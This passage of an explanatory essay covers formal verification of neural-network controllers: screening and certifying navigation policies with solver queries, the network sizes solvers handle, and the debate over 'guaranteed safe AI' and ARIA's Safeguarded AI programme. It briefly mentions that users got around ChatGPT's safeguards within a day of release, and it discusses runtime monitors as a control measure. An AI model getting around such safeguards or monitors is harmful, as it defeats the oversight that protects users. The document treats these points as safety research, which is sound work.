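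The property needs to be stated exactly because its label can be wrong. Eliyahu and colleagues report that whiRL proved their first property of DeepRM, which concerns five small jobs waiting while the machines are half busy. But the sentence reporting the proof describes their second property, which concerns one large job waiting while all the machines are free. They list that second property as violated, so a reader can't tell which of the two DeepRM satisfies.

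### Screening many policies and certifying one

A developer can reject a policy on the basis of one SAT answer confirmed by replay, even if other queries return no answer. The developer can certify the policy only if every required query returns UNSAT, so a single timeout prevents certification.

Screening can therefore start with the fastest queries and drop each policy at its first violation. In the navigation study, the one-step collision queries took seconds and eliminated 752 of the 780 policies, leaving none trained with DDQN, 4 with Reinforce and 24 with PPO. If the aim had been only to find a good policy, the remaining 28 would have needed at most 56 twelve-step queries instead of 1,560. Even if all 56 had timed out, they would have taken 672 hours, compared with the 5,400 hours the study spent on timeouts alone. Amir and colleagues also wanted to compare the three training algorithms,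 which required the full set.

The six properties together eliminated 778 policies and left two, both trained with PPO. The published counts don't show whether all six queries returned UNSAT for both. PPO policies account for 68 of the unresolved cycle queries and for the one unresolved two-step query. With two candidates, at most four cycle queries could be unresolved, so a developer could run each for weeks or try several solvers. For certification, the queries should also omit the margin.

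A policy with six UNSAT answers might still not be useful. Amir and colleagues measured the distance to an obstacle straight ahead below which each of the two policies never moves forward. One may still move forward when the obstacle is slightly more than 0.42 metres away, whereas the other never does at less than 0.88 metres. The more cautious policy may fail to reach a target near an obstacle.

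### Network sizes handled so far

These are some of the largest multi-step queries that exact solvers have answered:

| Network | Neurons per copy | Steps | Total neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation policy | 32 | 12 | 384 |
| Aurora, excellent conditions | 48 | 10 | 480 |
| Recurrent spacecraft-landing policy | 64 | 10 | 640 |
| Pensieve, slow connection | 384 | 8 | 3,072 |

The k-induction proofs for the retrained spacecraft controller go up to k = 12, and its earlier version had 512 hidden nodes.

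Networks this small can still be useful. Eliyahu and colleagues list published networks that manage computer systems, such as schedulers and database optimisers, and most have between 20 and about 1,500 neurons. But a language model with three billion parameters has about six million times as many as a navigation policy with 483.

### The dispute over guarantees for large AI systems

Dalrymple and colleagues, including Clark Barrett, who helped develop Reluplex, nevertheless argue that developers of highly capable AI should have to supply quantitative safety guarantees. Their approach, "guaranteed safe AI", has three components. A world model describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification *relative to the world model*. In a multi-step query, the transition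 relation is the world model and the forbidden behaviour is the negation of the safety specification.

The guarantee can be a proof or a sound upper limit on the probability of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, with a proof short enough for people to read. Most of the lower levels are kinds of testing, and only levels 8 to 10 give strong guarantees. An UNSAT answer from a sound solver belongs at level 9.

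One argument against relying on tests is that testers can miss serious failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day. Passing tests is therefore weak evidence of safety when people are actively looking for failures, but proving safety may still be infeasible.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a maintainer of the software-testing library Hypothesis argues that even a model with a few billion parameters is far beyond what verification tools can usefully handle. The speaker adds that proofs which treat floating-point numbers as real numbers are irrelevant to the model that actually runs. The point about size is hard to dispute, but the one about floating-point numbers goes too far for small controllers, where a margin can absorb rounding errors. Marzari and colleagues add that transformers, the networks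 behind most language models, use operations that are not piecewise linear and take in histories of varying length, which existing methods handle poorly.

Supporters of guarantees mostly reply that the proof need not cover the large network. Dalrymple and colleagues would also accept a proof about the system's output, such as a program it has written. For autonomous cars, they suggest monitors that check whether the world model's assumptions still hold, and a simpler backup system that meets a smaller safety specification. The speaker in *Provably Safe AI*, a talk in favour of the approach, describes extracting the algorithm that a network has learned, rewriting it in Python and proving the code correct. The example, which the speaker calls a toy, is a network that adds numbers. Such a proof covers the extracted code, so it makes the system safer only if the code replaces the network. The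 speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* doubts that explicit software can match machine learning at what machine learning does best.

Another objection is that a proof moves the difficulty into the world model. The essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* gives the example of the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Engineers formally verified that its software would run as designed, but no proof covered the landing itself. The essay puts the historical failure rate of Mars missions at about 50% and attributes about a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would only reduce the failure rate to about 40%.

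Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every safety argument rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is sound, although an explicit assumption can still be false. They also argue that if an AI system can plan well enough to be dangerous, a sufficiently accurate world model must be possible. This argument is weaker, because a planner needs only one plan that works, whereas a proof must cover everything that could happen. A model good enough for planning may therefore be far too rough for a proof.

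The two sides also disagree about what the proposal promises. The essay argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating whole human bodies for years. A reader's reply, published with the essay, calls this a straw man, because Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens. Checking a sequence against a fixed list is much easier. But the essay also cites a passage where they propose limiting the risk of harmful applications for any given sequence, and the essay's objection does apply to that broader goal.

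The main attempt to put the proposal into practice, a programme called Safeguarded AI that Dalrymple launched at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), has since changed course. In November 2025, ARIA (2025) explained that it had stopped selecting a team to develop the machine-learning capabilities the programme's workflow needed because it expected many of them to arrive soon without dedicated funding. Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes in its updated thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that the original aim was to show that frontier AI could deliver economic benefits in business- and safety-critical domains. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page describes a new focus on general tools for mathematical assurance and on cybersecurity, with Dalrymple as technical adviser. ARIA also named microelectronics as a likely early application.

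ARIA attributed the change to rapid progress in AI, not to a failure of formal verification, so it doesn't vindicate the critics. But the change moves the work towards software and chips, where much of the environment that a proof has to model is itself code or circuitry. Success there would be weak evidence that anyone can build an adequate world model for an AI system that deals with people.
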